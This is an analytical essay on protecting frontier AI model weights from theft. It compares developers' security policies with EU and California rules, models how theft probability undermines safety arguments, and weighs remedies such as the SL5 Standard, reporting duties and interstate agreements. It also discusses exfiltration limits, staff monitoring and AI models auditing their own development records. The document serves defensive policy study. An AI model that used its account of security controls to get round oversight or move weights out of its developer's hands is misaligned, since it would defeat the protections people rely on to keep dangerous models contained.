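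Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. They differ in how they treat security.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not use RAND's security levels. It rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical, and a model rated High needs several kinds of security control, such as restricted access, layered defenses and independent audits. In hacking, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for models rated Critical, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that rating.

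As written, OpenAI's policy is closer to Anthropic's old promise than to Anthropic's new policy, because OpenAI would have to stop development. But OpenAI decides what the Critical standard is, and could write one that does not require protection against state attackers. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

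Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, uses RAND's scale more fully. It recommends security at about SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI progress, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Google therefore recommends only SL3 at roughly the point where Anthropic recommends SL4. Like Anthropic, Google says its actions may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections.

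#### Europe and California

Developers of the most capable models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for states, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code does not specify a RAND level. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of such models to provide adequate cybersecurity. The Code's wording appears to cover more insiders than ASL-3, which leaves out those best placed to steal the weights.

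California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, and the state can fine a developer that does not follow its framework. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by publishing modest plans and carrying them out. Anthropic meets these requirements through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy would not necessarily break the law.

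SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a developer discovered that a foreign intelligence service had quietly stolen its weights, it might therefore have no duty to report the theft under that part of the law, even though the theft could undermine its published safety arguments.

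| Document | Trigger | Security called for | Is it binding? | Level assessed, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (replaced) | A model can dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4, against theft by states | Yes, until Anthropic changed the policy | At or just below SL3 |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to | Roughly SL4 | No, a recommendation to the industry | At or just below SL3 |
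| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A model rated Critical | A standard that OpenAI had still to write | Company policy, with an exception for competition | At or just below SL3 |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | AI can automate any of Google's AI research teams | About SL4 | No, a recommendation | None published |
| EU Code of Practice | A model poses systemic risk | Enough to stop the attackers the developer names | On those who sign; the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity | Not applicable |
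| California's SB 53 | A large company develops a frontier model | Whatever the developer has published | Yes, by law | Not applicable |

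## How much a safety argument is worth if theft is plausible

No frontier developer has committed to a date by which its weights will be secure against theft by states, so anyone who relies on a safety argument today has to allow for some chance of theft. How much this weakens the argument depends on how likely theft is and how much more dangerous the model would be if it were stolen.

### The calculation

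Let *t* be the chance that someone steals the weights while the model still matters. Let *k* be the risk of a catastrophe if the developer keeps the weights, and *s* the risk if someone steals them. Then:

total risk = (1 − *t*) × *k* + *t* × *s*

A typical safety argument puts a limit only on *k*, because its evidence is about the model as the developer runs it. Suppose *k* is 0.1% (the threshold Clymer and colleagues used as an example), *s* is 5% and *t* is 20%. These numbers are illustrative.

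| Change | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% | 1.08% |
| Cut *k* tenfold | 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 5% | 1.008% |
| Halve *t* | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% | 0.59% |
| Halve *s* | 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2.5% | 0.58% |

The total is almost eleven times the risk the developer argued for. Making the model ten times safer on the developer's own servers might take years of research and would remove only about 7% of the total, while halving the chance of theft would remove 45%.

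Theft contributes more than half of the total once *t* exceeds *k* / (*k* + *s*), which is about 2% here. If the developer cuts *k* to 0.01%, this threshold falls to 0.2%. Better safeguards therefore lower the chance of theft at which theft accounts for most of the total.

The formula is a special case of one that applies to any estimate of a very small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the chance *given that its argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, they get:

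*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. In one real case, researchers found a gap in a particle collider's safety analysis after the collider had been running for five years.

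A developer already knows that the premise of secure weights might fail, whereas nobody knew in advance where the flaw in the collider argument would be. Anthropic has published a list of attackers it does not claim to stop. A reader therefore has more reason to include *t* in the calculation than to include an unknown mistake.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could lower an estimate of an ordinary risk as easily as raise it. When an estimate is already tiny, they argue, uncertainty is more likely to raise it, because almost any other value would be higher. In the example, the total would fall below *k* only if a stolen model carried less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

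### When a stolen copy is not much more dangerous

The result changes greatly if *s* is close to *k*. In the table, *k* is 0.1%, *t* is 20%, and only *s* varies.

| *s* | Total risk | After cutting *k* tenfold | After halving *t* | Break-even *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.028% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 0.12% | 0.048% | 0.11% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.28% | 0.208% | 0.19% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.08% | 1.008% | 0.59% | 2% |
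| 20% | 4.08% | 4.008% | 2.09% | 0.5% |

When *s* equals *k*, the chance of theft makes no difference, and the developer should spend its effort on the model itself. A good inability argument can put a developer in this position, since a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is also too weak in a thief's hands. Claims that capable thieves gain little, that a stolen model stays aligned, and that thieves lack computing power are all reasons to think *s* is low.

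But a reader has to be very confident in such claims before ignoring theft. Suppose someone is 90% sure that *s* equals *k* and thinks there is a 10% chance that *s* is 5%. The average value of *s* is then 0.59%, which makes the total risk about 0.2%, still twice what the developer argued for.

### Where an estimate of *t* could come from

Nobody has published an estimate of *t* for a particular model, and RAND does not assign probabilities to its security levels. The few public figures come from individuals and small polls, and each measures something slightly different.

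Ryan Greenblatt defines "state-proof" security as an 80–90% chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years, which he thinks is roughly what SL5 provides. Such an effort would therefore succeed 10–20% of the time. In the example above, a *t* of 10–20% gives a total risk of 0.59–1.08%, nearly all of it from theft. So even a developer at SL5, which RAND thought was out of reach in 2024, could not treat theft as a minor correction unless *s* was also low. With *t* at 10%, *s* would have to be below 0.9% for theft to contribute less than half the total risk.

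Greenblatt's figure assumes that a state tries to steal the weights. If there is only a 50% chance that it tries, *t* falls to 5–10%. If two states each try independently, *t* rises to 19–36%. Another commenter, who used to work in formal security, told Greenblatt that no set of measures could give a file that people are using 80% protection for two years.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, instead places a developer at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. Over a longer period, this standard is much weaker than Greenblatt's, although it sounds stricter. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 12 consecutive two-month attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once over the two years. The true figure is probably lower, because defenses that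 stop one attempt may well stop the next.

Dean expected the leading US developer to be at level 3 in December 2026, which is close to where the recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic. The scenario places China's theft of the weights soon afterwards, in early 2027, but the polls that Dean reports from two AI security workshops are more useful for estimating *t*:

- In November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. Two disagreed.
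- In January 2025, ten people put the chance that a computing cluster the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028 at 41.5%.
- The same ten thought there was a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project tried to select against this.

The November poll gives a rough lower limit on the group's average estimate of the chance of theft. If the 21 who agreed each thought theft was at least 50% likely and the other six thought it impossible, the average would be at least 39% over about five years, or roughly 9% a year. Split evenly among four leading companies, that is a little over 2% a year each, which is already past the break-even point in the example. However, people who attend workshops on AI security may worry more about theft than other experts do.

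Oliver Habryka's guess of about 6% a year is for a different thief, a cloud company that decides to steal a competitor's weights. Even if every attempt succeeded, *t* from this source would be at most 6%, and that guess seems high. A cloud company would also probably keep the model to itself and run it with some safeguards, so *s* would be lower than for most thieves.

| Source of the figure | *t* | Period | Total risk if *k* = 0.1% and *s* = 5% |
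|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka, theft by a cloud company | Up to 6% | One year | Up to 0.39% |
| Greenblatt, a top-priority state effort against SL5 | 10–20% | Two years | 0.59–1.08% |
| Dean's definition, 12 independent attempts | 46% | Two years | 2.35% |

These figures are too uncertain to give a precise estimate of total risk, but are more useful for comparison with the break-even point. Theft would be a small part of the risk in the example only if *t* were well below 2%, and none of the estimates for states is that low. Those estimates also assume SL5 or an attacker matched to the developer's level, and a state could steal the weights more easily from a developer at SL3.

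### No theft of a leading closed model is publicly known

The public knows of no case in which someone stole a leading closed model from its developer's servers. This suggests that stealing weights may be harder than these figures imply, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the public would be to hear of such a theft.

A developer is likely to detect the theft if the thief publishes the model. Banerjee notes in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state released it or sold access to it, for example by training the model in advance to react to a secret passphrase. Nobody has found such a copy, which is good evidence that no one has stolen and published a leading closed model.

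A state that uses the model quietly is much harder to notice. According to RAND, most skilled, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers working for Russian intelligence had access to government agencies and large technology companies for an estimated 14 months. The ten people in Dean's January poll gave a 46.9% chance that, if a state stole weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. The government or the developer would then have to decide to tell the public.

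Suppose a reader initially put the chance that a state had already stolen a leading model at 20%. If the authorities would have noticed 47% of the time and told the public in half of those cases, the public would have heard of about a quarter of such thefts. Hearing nothing should then lower the reader's estimate only to 16%. If the public would have heard 90% of the time, hearing nothing would lower it to about 2%. The authorities may be more likely to notice eventually than within a month, so 16% may be somewhat too high, but a 90% chance of the public hearing is not realistic when the thief is an intelligence service.

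Publicly known break-ins are often ones that the intruders wanted to report. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, the bug hunters who used Claude to break into ChatGPT were three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India. They had good reason to tell OpenAI, whereas spies would have kept the break-in secret.

In about May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*, a small play-money market, gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2027 that a cyber attack had taken its weights. Taken literally, this implies an even higher chance of theft, since a company cannot announce a theft it has not discovered. But two participants who bet against an announcement, both apparently bots, put the chance at 18% and about 25%, and one pointed out that companies have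 every incentive to play down a breach. With less than a month left, no such announcement seems to have come. That is evidence against the market's figure, but only weak evidence against a theft that went undiscovered or undisclosed.

### Stolen models go out of date

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, and developers soon have better ones, so *t* covers only the period in which the model still matters. If the chance of theft is 1% a month, *t* is 21% for a model that matters for two years but only 6% for one that matters for six months. In the example, shortening the period from two years to six months reduces the total risk from about 1.15% to 0.39%, but theft still contributes about three-quarters of the total. The model would have to stop mattering within about two months for theft to contribute less than half.

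How long a stolen model matters depends on what the thief wants it for. A rival that wants to overtake the developer needs a recent model. Someone who wants to make a known biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough to help, and it remains good enough when better models appear. It stops mattering only when society is better protected or the same help is freely available elsewhere.

For some abilities, that could take years. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption will be useful to a spy agency until organisations have replaced the weak systems. It could remain useful even after that, because replacing the encryption would not protect information that adversaries have already copied. Faisal reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

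Ageing also reduces the risk for a single model more than it does for the company. Anthropic had four successive Mythos models between April and November 2026. Each new model made its predecessor less valuable, but Anthropic always had one worth stealing, and a spy with lasting access could copy the next model too. A safety argument for a single model can therefore rely on the period of risk being short, while the chance that the company loses some important model keeps growing.

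### A state might build an equal model anyway

A state that could steal a leading model might also be able to build one. If so, the theft would only make the danger arrive sooner, and the developer should be responsible only for the risk this adds.

Let *e* be the chance that the thief would have had an equally dangerous model at the same time without stealing it. The original formula can be rewritten as *k* + *t* × (*s* − *k*), and counting only the added risk gives:

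*k* + *t* × (1 − *e*) × (*s* − *k*)

An *e* of 50% has the same effect as halving *t*, so the risk in the example falls from 1.08% to 0.59%. If *e* is 90%, it falls to about 0.2%, which is still twice *k*.

There are good reasons to think *e* is well above zero. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the US. Distillation narrows it too. Developers may be able to stop direct attempts at distillation fairly easily, but it is harder to stop rivals from buying records of other people's conversations with a model (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

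But *e* depends on timing. When a new model is finished, *e* is low for the abilities that make the model worth stealing. A year later, *e* may be high, if Amodei is right about how short the US lead is. Most of the added risk comes in the first months, when defenders have also had the least time to prepare.

It also depends on who gets the copy. China's ability to build an equal model doesn't show that a criminal gang or an extremist group could have obtained one without a leak. If rivals catch up by distilling the developer's models, some of the danger that was supposedly coming anyway also results from the developer's work.

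A developer that uses this reasoning should apply it to *k* as well. If other companies would soon offer an equally dangerous service, the developer's own service adds less risk too. Counting only the added risk from theft but all the risk from the developer's copies would understate the importance of theft. Added risk is the right measure for deciding whether to train or guard a model, but someone who wants to know how much danger there is, such as a government planning its defenses, needs to know the total risk.

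### What the argument still gives

Even if theft is fairly likely, good safeguards prevent a lot of harm. Suppose the developer's own copies, without safeguards, would be as dangerous as a stolen copy. The risk in the example would then be 5% whether or not anyone stole the weights. With safeguards it is 1.08%, so they remove nearly 80% of the risk. In general, safeguards keep a fraction 1 − *t* of their value, where *t* is the chance that someone steals the weights. But the developer would be wrong to report the risk as 0.1%.

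The argument also remains valid as a conditional claim that the risk is no more than *k* if the developer keeps the weights. Other people can combine that with their own estimate of *t*. An intelligence agency may know far more than the developer about which states are trying to steal weights and how capable they are, but far less about how the model behaves. The agency could use the developer's figure for *k* without accepting the developer's view of its own security. If security later improves, the total risk falls without anyone having to repeat the tests.

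A limit on *k* covers accidents on the developer's servers and misuse by ordinary customers. These are the risks that most people who use the model or live alongside it will encounter. The developer's copies keep running after a theft, and their safeguards still stop a customer who has no stolen copy from getting help with a weapon.

Finally, the formula helps a developer decide where to put more effort. In the example, removing every remaining risk from the developer's own copies would lower the total by only 0.08 percentage points, while reducing *t* from 20% to 18% would lower it by 0.098 points. The developer should therefore prefer security work if it can achieve that reduction at a similar cost. There is a reason to think it often can. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls weight security one of the most tractable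 problems in AI safety because solving it requires no new fundamental science. The most expensive measures at SL4 and SL5 may still cost more than they are worth to a company whose models are not very dangerous when stolen.

The best kind of security work depends on the thief. Suppose the developer faces these possibilities:

| Outcome | Chance | Risk if it happens | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
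| No theft | 83% | 0.1% | 0.083% |
| A state steals the weights and keeps them secret | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| A criminal or insider steals the weights and publishes them | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |

The state is much more likely to succeed, but the criminal or insider adds more risk because so many people could use the published copy. Halving the chance of theft by a criminal or insider would lower the total risk by about 0.2 points, while halving the chance of theft by the state would lower it by about 0.07. On these numbers, a developer just below SL3 should finish its protection against criminals and its own staff before starting on measures needed only against states. The opposite order could be better if the state's copy were likely to leak, or if the model could give the state a dangerous advantage by itself.

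## Ways to make safety arguments hold despite theft

A developer can respond to the risk of theft by making theft less likely, by limiting the harm a stolen copy could do, or by claiming less in its safety argument. Better security lowers *t*, the chance of theft, while agreements and quick warnings can lower *s*, the risk once someone has stolen the weights. Claiming less changes neither number, but a developer could do it before its next risk report.

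| Remedy | What it repairs | Main cost | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against top-priority state operations | Lowers *t* for every attacker | New buildings and chips, slower research | 2028 or 2029 |
| Fewer copies and fewer people with access | Lowers *t*, mostly for criminals and insiders | Engineers' time, less convenient research | Months |
| Delaying training or wide use | Postpones the date from which theft matters | Part of the developer's lead, and revenue | At once |
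| Rewriting the argument | Makes the conclusion match the evidence | A less reassuring headline | The next risk report |
| A duty to report theft | Lowers *s* by warning defenders | Embarrassment and legal risk for the developer | When a legislature acts |
| A safety agreement between states | Lowers *s* for copies that members take | Inspections and political effort | Probably years |

### The SL5 Standard

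The most detailed plan for stopping the strongest attackers comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though this does not mean either endorses the draft. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

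The draft therefore concentrates on work that a company has to start years ahead. Its most dangerous models would run on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. Three kinds of preparation take especially long:

- Buildings need continuous walls, floors and ceilings that block radio signals and sound, with no wireless devices inside. The racks that hold the chips need their own shielding.
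- AI chips have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or opens the hardware. Chip makers must design this in before manufacturing begins. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally do not aim to stop physical attacks.
- Staff go through one of five levels of vetting and monitoring. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must always be present.

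Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that even a thief who defeats every other protection cannot get the weights out in a reasonable time. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that researchers need. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and copies of the model working as automated researchers write 10 billion tokens a day. At four bytes per token, that is 40 gigabytes a day, and a link with just enough capacity to carry that text could carry out the full weights in 50 days. If the company let only 5% of the text leave, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, and cut the link's capacity to match, the theft would take 1,000 days. Stealing a useful copy a tenth of the size would still take only 100 days. The thief would then also have to get the data out of the wider isolated network.

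#### What SL5 would and would not repair

An SL5 network has no systems that the public can reach, so a company could not protect a model to this standard while selling access to it over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 for a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling it. SL5 would support a safety argument about that model, but not one about Claude Mythos 5 while Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5, because the two have the same weights.

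Some of the requirements may also be unworkable. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links against states. If encryption cannot, training one model across several sites might be impossible. According to the draft, current methods also cannot reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

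The dates are a larger problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, the task force's parent organisation, predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If the company and the task force are both right about their dates, such a model will exist for at least a year before SL5 does.

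### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, thinks companies will not close this gap alone. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises its models, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and employee credentials. Current safety arguments lack evidence from attackers comparable to the ones the developer needs to stop, and these exercises would provide it.

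The most expensive part of the plan is a government-owned SL5 data centre, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Before building it, the government would run small pilot sites that could operate a model but not train one. Nevo suggests using these sites in an emergency to house a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected. This could be the most useful part of the plan in the near term, because a developer that discovers such a model today has nowhere to keep it safe from a determined state.

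Nevo stresses that building these options would not by itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to use them straight away. That makes the plan easier to accept, but it also means a country could pay for the whole sprint and still have its best models on ordinary servers. Developers can cite SL5 in a safety argument only once the weights are under that protection.

### Anthropic's experiments with extreme security

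Anthropic has tried some of these ideas through what it calls moonshot projects. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its security and safety targets, the candidates in February 2026 included a trial of continuous staff vetting and a system that would limit even researchers to using models through a controlled interface. By April the company had chosen two other projects, a small-scale imitation of a research environment under extreme security and a way to prove which weights produced a given output.

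In May Anthropic postponed the first stage of the research environment from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on more ordinary improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. This doubt was significant because the SL5 Standard is based on isolation and Anthropic's staff had helped with the draft.

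The results of 19 October were more encouraging. Anthropic had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and had started putting some of the necessary controls into production. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". But it did not focus on physical security to match, and it gave no figure for the loss of productivity. The prototypes therefore make isolation look more practical, but they don't show that it would stop a state from stealing the weights.

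The other project produced a working way to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic now signs all the text that its models exchange internally, and the system has caught one harmless fault. The check supports the premise that no one has altered the developer's own copies, but it doesn't stop anyone from stealing a copy.

Anthropic's main security goal is now to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. The company redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, though its full-time employees, board and trust can read the full version. Outsiders can learn whether Anthropic believes it has met the goal, but will find it hard to judge how much safer the weights are.

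### Reducing what there is to steal

Smaller steps can work much sooner. In early April 2026, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority because it had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security and related work, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

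This is good evidence that a large company can improve quickly if it is willing to stop other work. But assessments months later put Anthropic at or just below SL3, so the effort was not enough to change which attackers the company can claim to stop.

Storing the weights at fewer sites also reduces the risk of theft. If, for illustration, a thief has an independent 3% chance per year of succeeding at each site, the chance of at least one theft is about 14% a year with five sites and about 6% with two. Using fewer sites means less capacity for customers, or longer delays for those far from a data centre. A developer could keep its most dangerous model at one or two sites and distribute only weaker models widely.

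Delay is the remedy a developer controls most fully. The developer can postpone training or restrict a finished model to a small team, which needs fewer copies and fewer accounts. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is a modest example. But a delay repairs the safety argument only if it lasts until security reaches a stated level. If it ends on a fixed date, or when competitors get too close, the developer may have the same security gap as before and a more valuable model to protect.

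### Rewriting the argument

A developer that cannot yet stop states from stealing its weights can still publish an honest safety argument. It should state in the main conclusion which attackers the argument excludes, because many readers never read the appendix. For example, it could change "the risk is low" to "the risk is low unless a state or an employee with access steals the weights". It should then analyze separately what would follow if one of them did.

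For Claude Mythos 5, such an analysis might contain the following parts.

| Part | Content | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and period | Which thieves the controls should stop, and until what date the model will matter | Security team |
| Chance of theft | A range for criminals, for insiders and for states, with reasons | Security team, checked by an intelligence agency |
| Abilities of the copy | Results without filters, and after the hacking and biology training that a capable thief could afford | Model testers |
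| Behaviour of the copy | Alignment tests repeated on retrained versions, including carelessly retrained ones | Alignment researchers |
| Spread | What happens if the thief keeps the copy, sells it or publishes it | Outside experts on weapons and cyber attack |
| Response | Whom the company would warn, how fast, and what they could do | Company leadership and government |
| Withdrawal | Findings that would cancel the conclusion | Someone outside the team that wrote it |

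Anthropic already does some of this by testing variants of its models that rarely refuse and publishing a list of the attackers outside the scope of its security protections. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss shows how to estimate what capabilities a thief could add to a stolen model. Estimates of the probability of theft would be rough, but a range of 5% to 30% would be more informative than no estimate. If publishing the range would help attackers, the developer could give it to a government agency and independent evaluators, and publish only the conclusion based on it.

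The response section matters most for a model like Mythos 5, whose hacking ability makes it immediately useful to a thief. A company that learned of a theft could give software makers priority access to the same model so they could look for flaws before the thief found them. This would lower *s*, provided the company had arranged it in advance.

#### Why one team should review both halves

The claims about security and alignment increasingly depend on each other. Anthropic aims to have AI searching its development records for suspicious behaviour by January 2027, and the security claim will then rest partly on those models doing the search honestly. The alignment claim assumes that security has kept outsiders from altering the models. If two teams each cite the other's conclusion, they could produce a circular argument.

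In a joint review, reviewers should ask what evidence would remain if either claim were false. For example, the company could have people, or an older model kept on separate machines, check a sample of the records. This takes time, but far less than new buildings or chips would.

#### Withdrawing the conclusion

Developers should also specify the conditions under which a safety argument no longer applies. For the security premise, these could include penetration testers reaching the weights, a large unexplained data transfer, a gap in the logs, or a new, unreviewed hosting site. A sharp rise in the hacking ability available to criminals should also count, since it weakens the old evidence even if nothing inside the company has changed.

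Withdrawing a safety argument after the weights are stolen stops customers and governments from relying on a figure that no longer holds, though it cannot bring the weights back. It should also stop the company from placing its next model behind the same defences. Because the company loses money by admitting the failure, its executives should not decide alone whether to withdraw the argument.

### Government standards and duties to report theft

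In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposes laws that would apply mainly to the largest developers. The company accepts that deploying a model safely does not make it safe if someone can steal it.

The framework would require a developer to report any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Unlike California's current rule, this requirement would apply even if no one died or was injured. Developers would lose much of their freedom to keep quiet, but the public might still hear nothing because the reports would be exempt from public records laws. Fifteen days is also a long time if a state is using the stolen copy to search for software flaws, so a first warning within a day or two would help defenders more.

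Developers would also have to protect the weights against outsiders and insiders, with protections "scaled to the consequences of compromise", and tell the agency what kinds of weakness their own tests had found. Anthropic proposes giving the unredacted risk report to independent evaluators, who could then check whether the security premise supports the conclusion.

The framework is weaker on enforcement. It sets no minimum security level such as SL4. One proposed ground for blocking a developer from releasing further models is that its models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model that is safe on the company's servers and dangerous only if stolen might not meet that test. Adding a few words about theft would fix this, but the agency would then need the expertise to judge a company's defences.

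*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, suggests that governments make security levels formal requirements and tighten them as models become more capable. It predicts that companies will need advice and support from intelligence and security agencies at the highest end of SL4 and SL5. A rule that applied to every large developer would address Nevo's point about competition, since no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying.

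### Agreements with the likely thieves

A different remedy follows from the exception in Anthropic's policy for attackers who have joined a credible safety agreement. If China and the United States both accepted the same strict safeguards, and each could verify that the other was applying them, a Chinese copy of an American model would be much less dangerous than one run in secret without safeguards.

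This would change the second premise of the usual safety argument from "every usable copy runs under the developer's own measures" to "every copy runs under adequate measures, whoever owns the machines."

In the earlier example, *k* was 0.1%, *s* was 5% and *t* was 20%, giving a total risk of 1.08%. Suppose states that later join an agreement account for 15 of the 20 percentage points in *t* and run any copy as safely as the developer would. The total falls to about 0.35%. If each state's copy has a one in five chance of leaking to someone outside the agreement, the total is about 0.49%. Members would therefore need good security as well as good safeguards, because thieves could otherwise target the least secure member.

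Verification would be the hardest part. The 2025 proposal includes reports on how companies use the largest data centres, and possibly inspections to check that no one has tampered with AI chips. These methods are better suited to finding a secret training run than a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An agreement would also have to limit what members' armies and spies do with the models. Otherwise, a state could follow every rule about accidents and still use a stolen copy to attack its neighbours.

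Relations between the likely members of an agreement are poor. The US agencies' September warning about distillation accused six China-based companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Until an agreement has worked for some time, a developer cannot use it to justify weaker protection of its weights. Good security also makes an agreement more attractive, because a state that can steal the best model has less reason to bargain for access to it.

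### The case against very strong security

#### Slower research

Under the SL5 Standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively where the weights are, because every program would first have to be tested and signed. This would particularly hinder safety research, since studying a model's inner workings requires direct access to the weights. A developer that prevents theft this way might therefore understand its own model less well.

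Thiergart and colleagues try to limit this by applying the strictest rules only to the most dangerous models. Researchers could experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network and run AI-written code there in confined environments without full human review. They could develop methods on weaker models and move those methods into the enclave once they worked. This should save considerable time, but it will not help with dangerous behaviour that appears only in the strongest model.

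The draft also leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring it calls for is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California. A company that avoided the screening problem by excluding foreign researchers would lose some of the people best able to make its models safe.

#### Less outside scrutiny

An isolated site is also hard to inspect. Visitors would need a constant escort, and the company's own security chief would certify the building. The draft questions whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Outsiders have found faults at Anthropic when it let them in, and a developer could use security as an excuse to stop letting them in.

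Testers do not need to hold the weights, however, because they can send the model questions through a controlled interface. Anthropic's method for tracing outputs to specific weights might let them confirm that they are testing the right model. Some evaluators will need deeper access, and Anthropic's framework would require their security to match their level of access. The company plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support evaluators who work inside developers. If very strong security comes with a legal right of access for these evaluators, most of this objection no longer applies, but without that right the objection is serious.

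#### Power for whoever holds the weights

Better engineering cannot answer the objection that securing the weights could concentrate power. A company with the only copy of a model able to do the work of thousands of researchers could gain a great advantage over competitors, customers and perhaps its own government. Intensive monitoring and restrictions on former employees would also make it harder for staff to warn the public. On this view, the possibility of a leak is a crude check on the company.

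Theft is a poor check on concentrated power because it gives a copy of the model to whoever is best at stealing, most likely an intelligence service, rather than to the public. It may leave everyone else worse off. People who want a model to be widely available can argue for publishing its weights, which would at least give defenders the same access as attackers.

Strong security can also restrain the people in charge. If copying or altering the weights always takes two authorised people, a chief executive cannot secretly do it alone. Anthropic's policy recommends controls that apply even to chief executives, and its framework would also protect employees who report dangers to the authorities. These measures stop someone from secretly taking or changing a model, but they don't stop a company's leaders from openly deciding to use it for their own advantage.

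Government ownership would shift the same problem to the state. In Nevo's plan, the state would own the most secure data centres and run them through partnerships like those behind the US national laboratories. The plan covers who may enter the buildings, but not who may decide how the models are used. A legislature that pays for such a site should settle this, and give courts and outside inspectors a role, before anyone moves the weights in.
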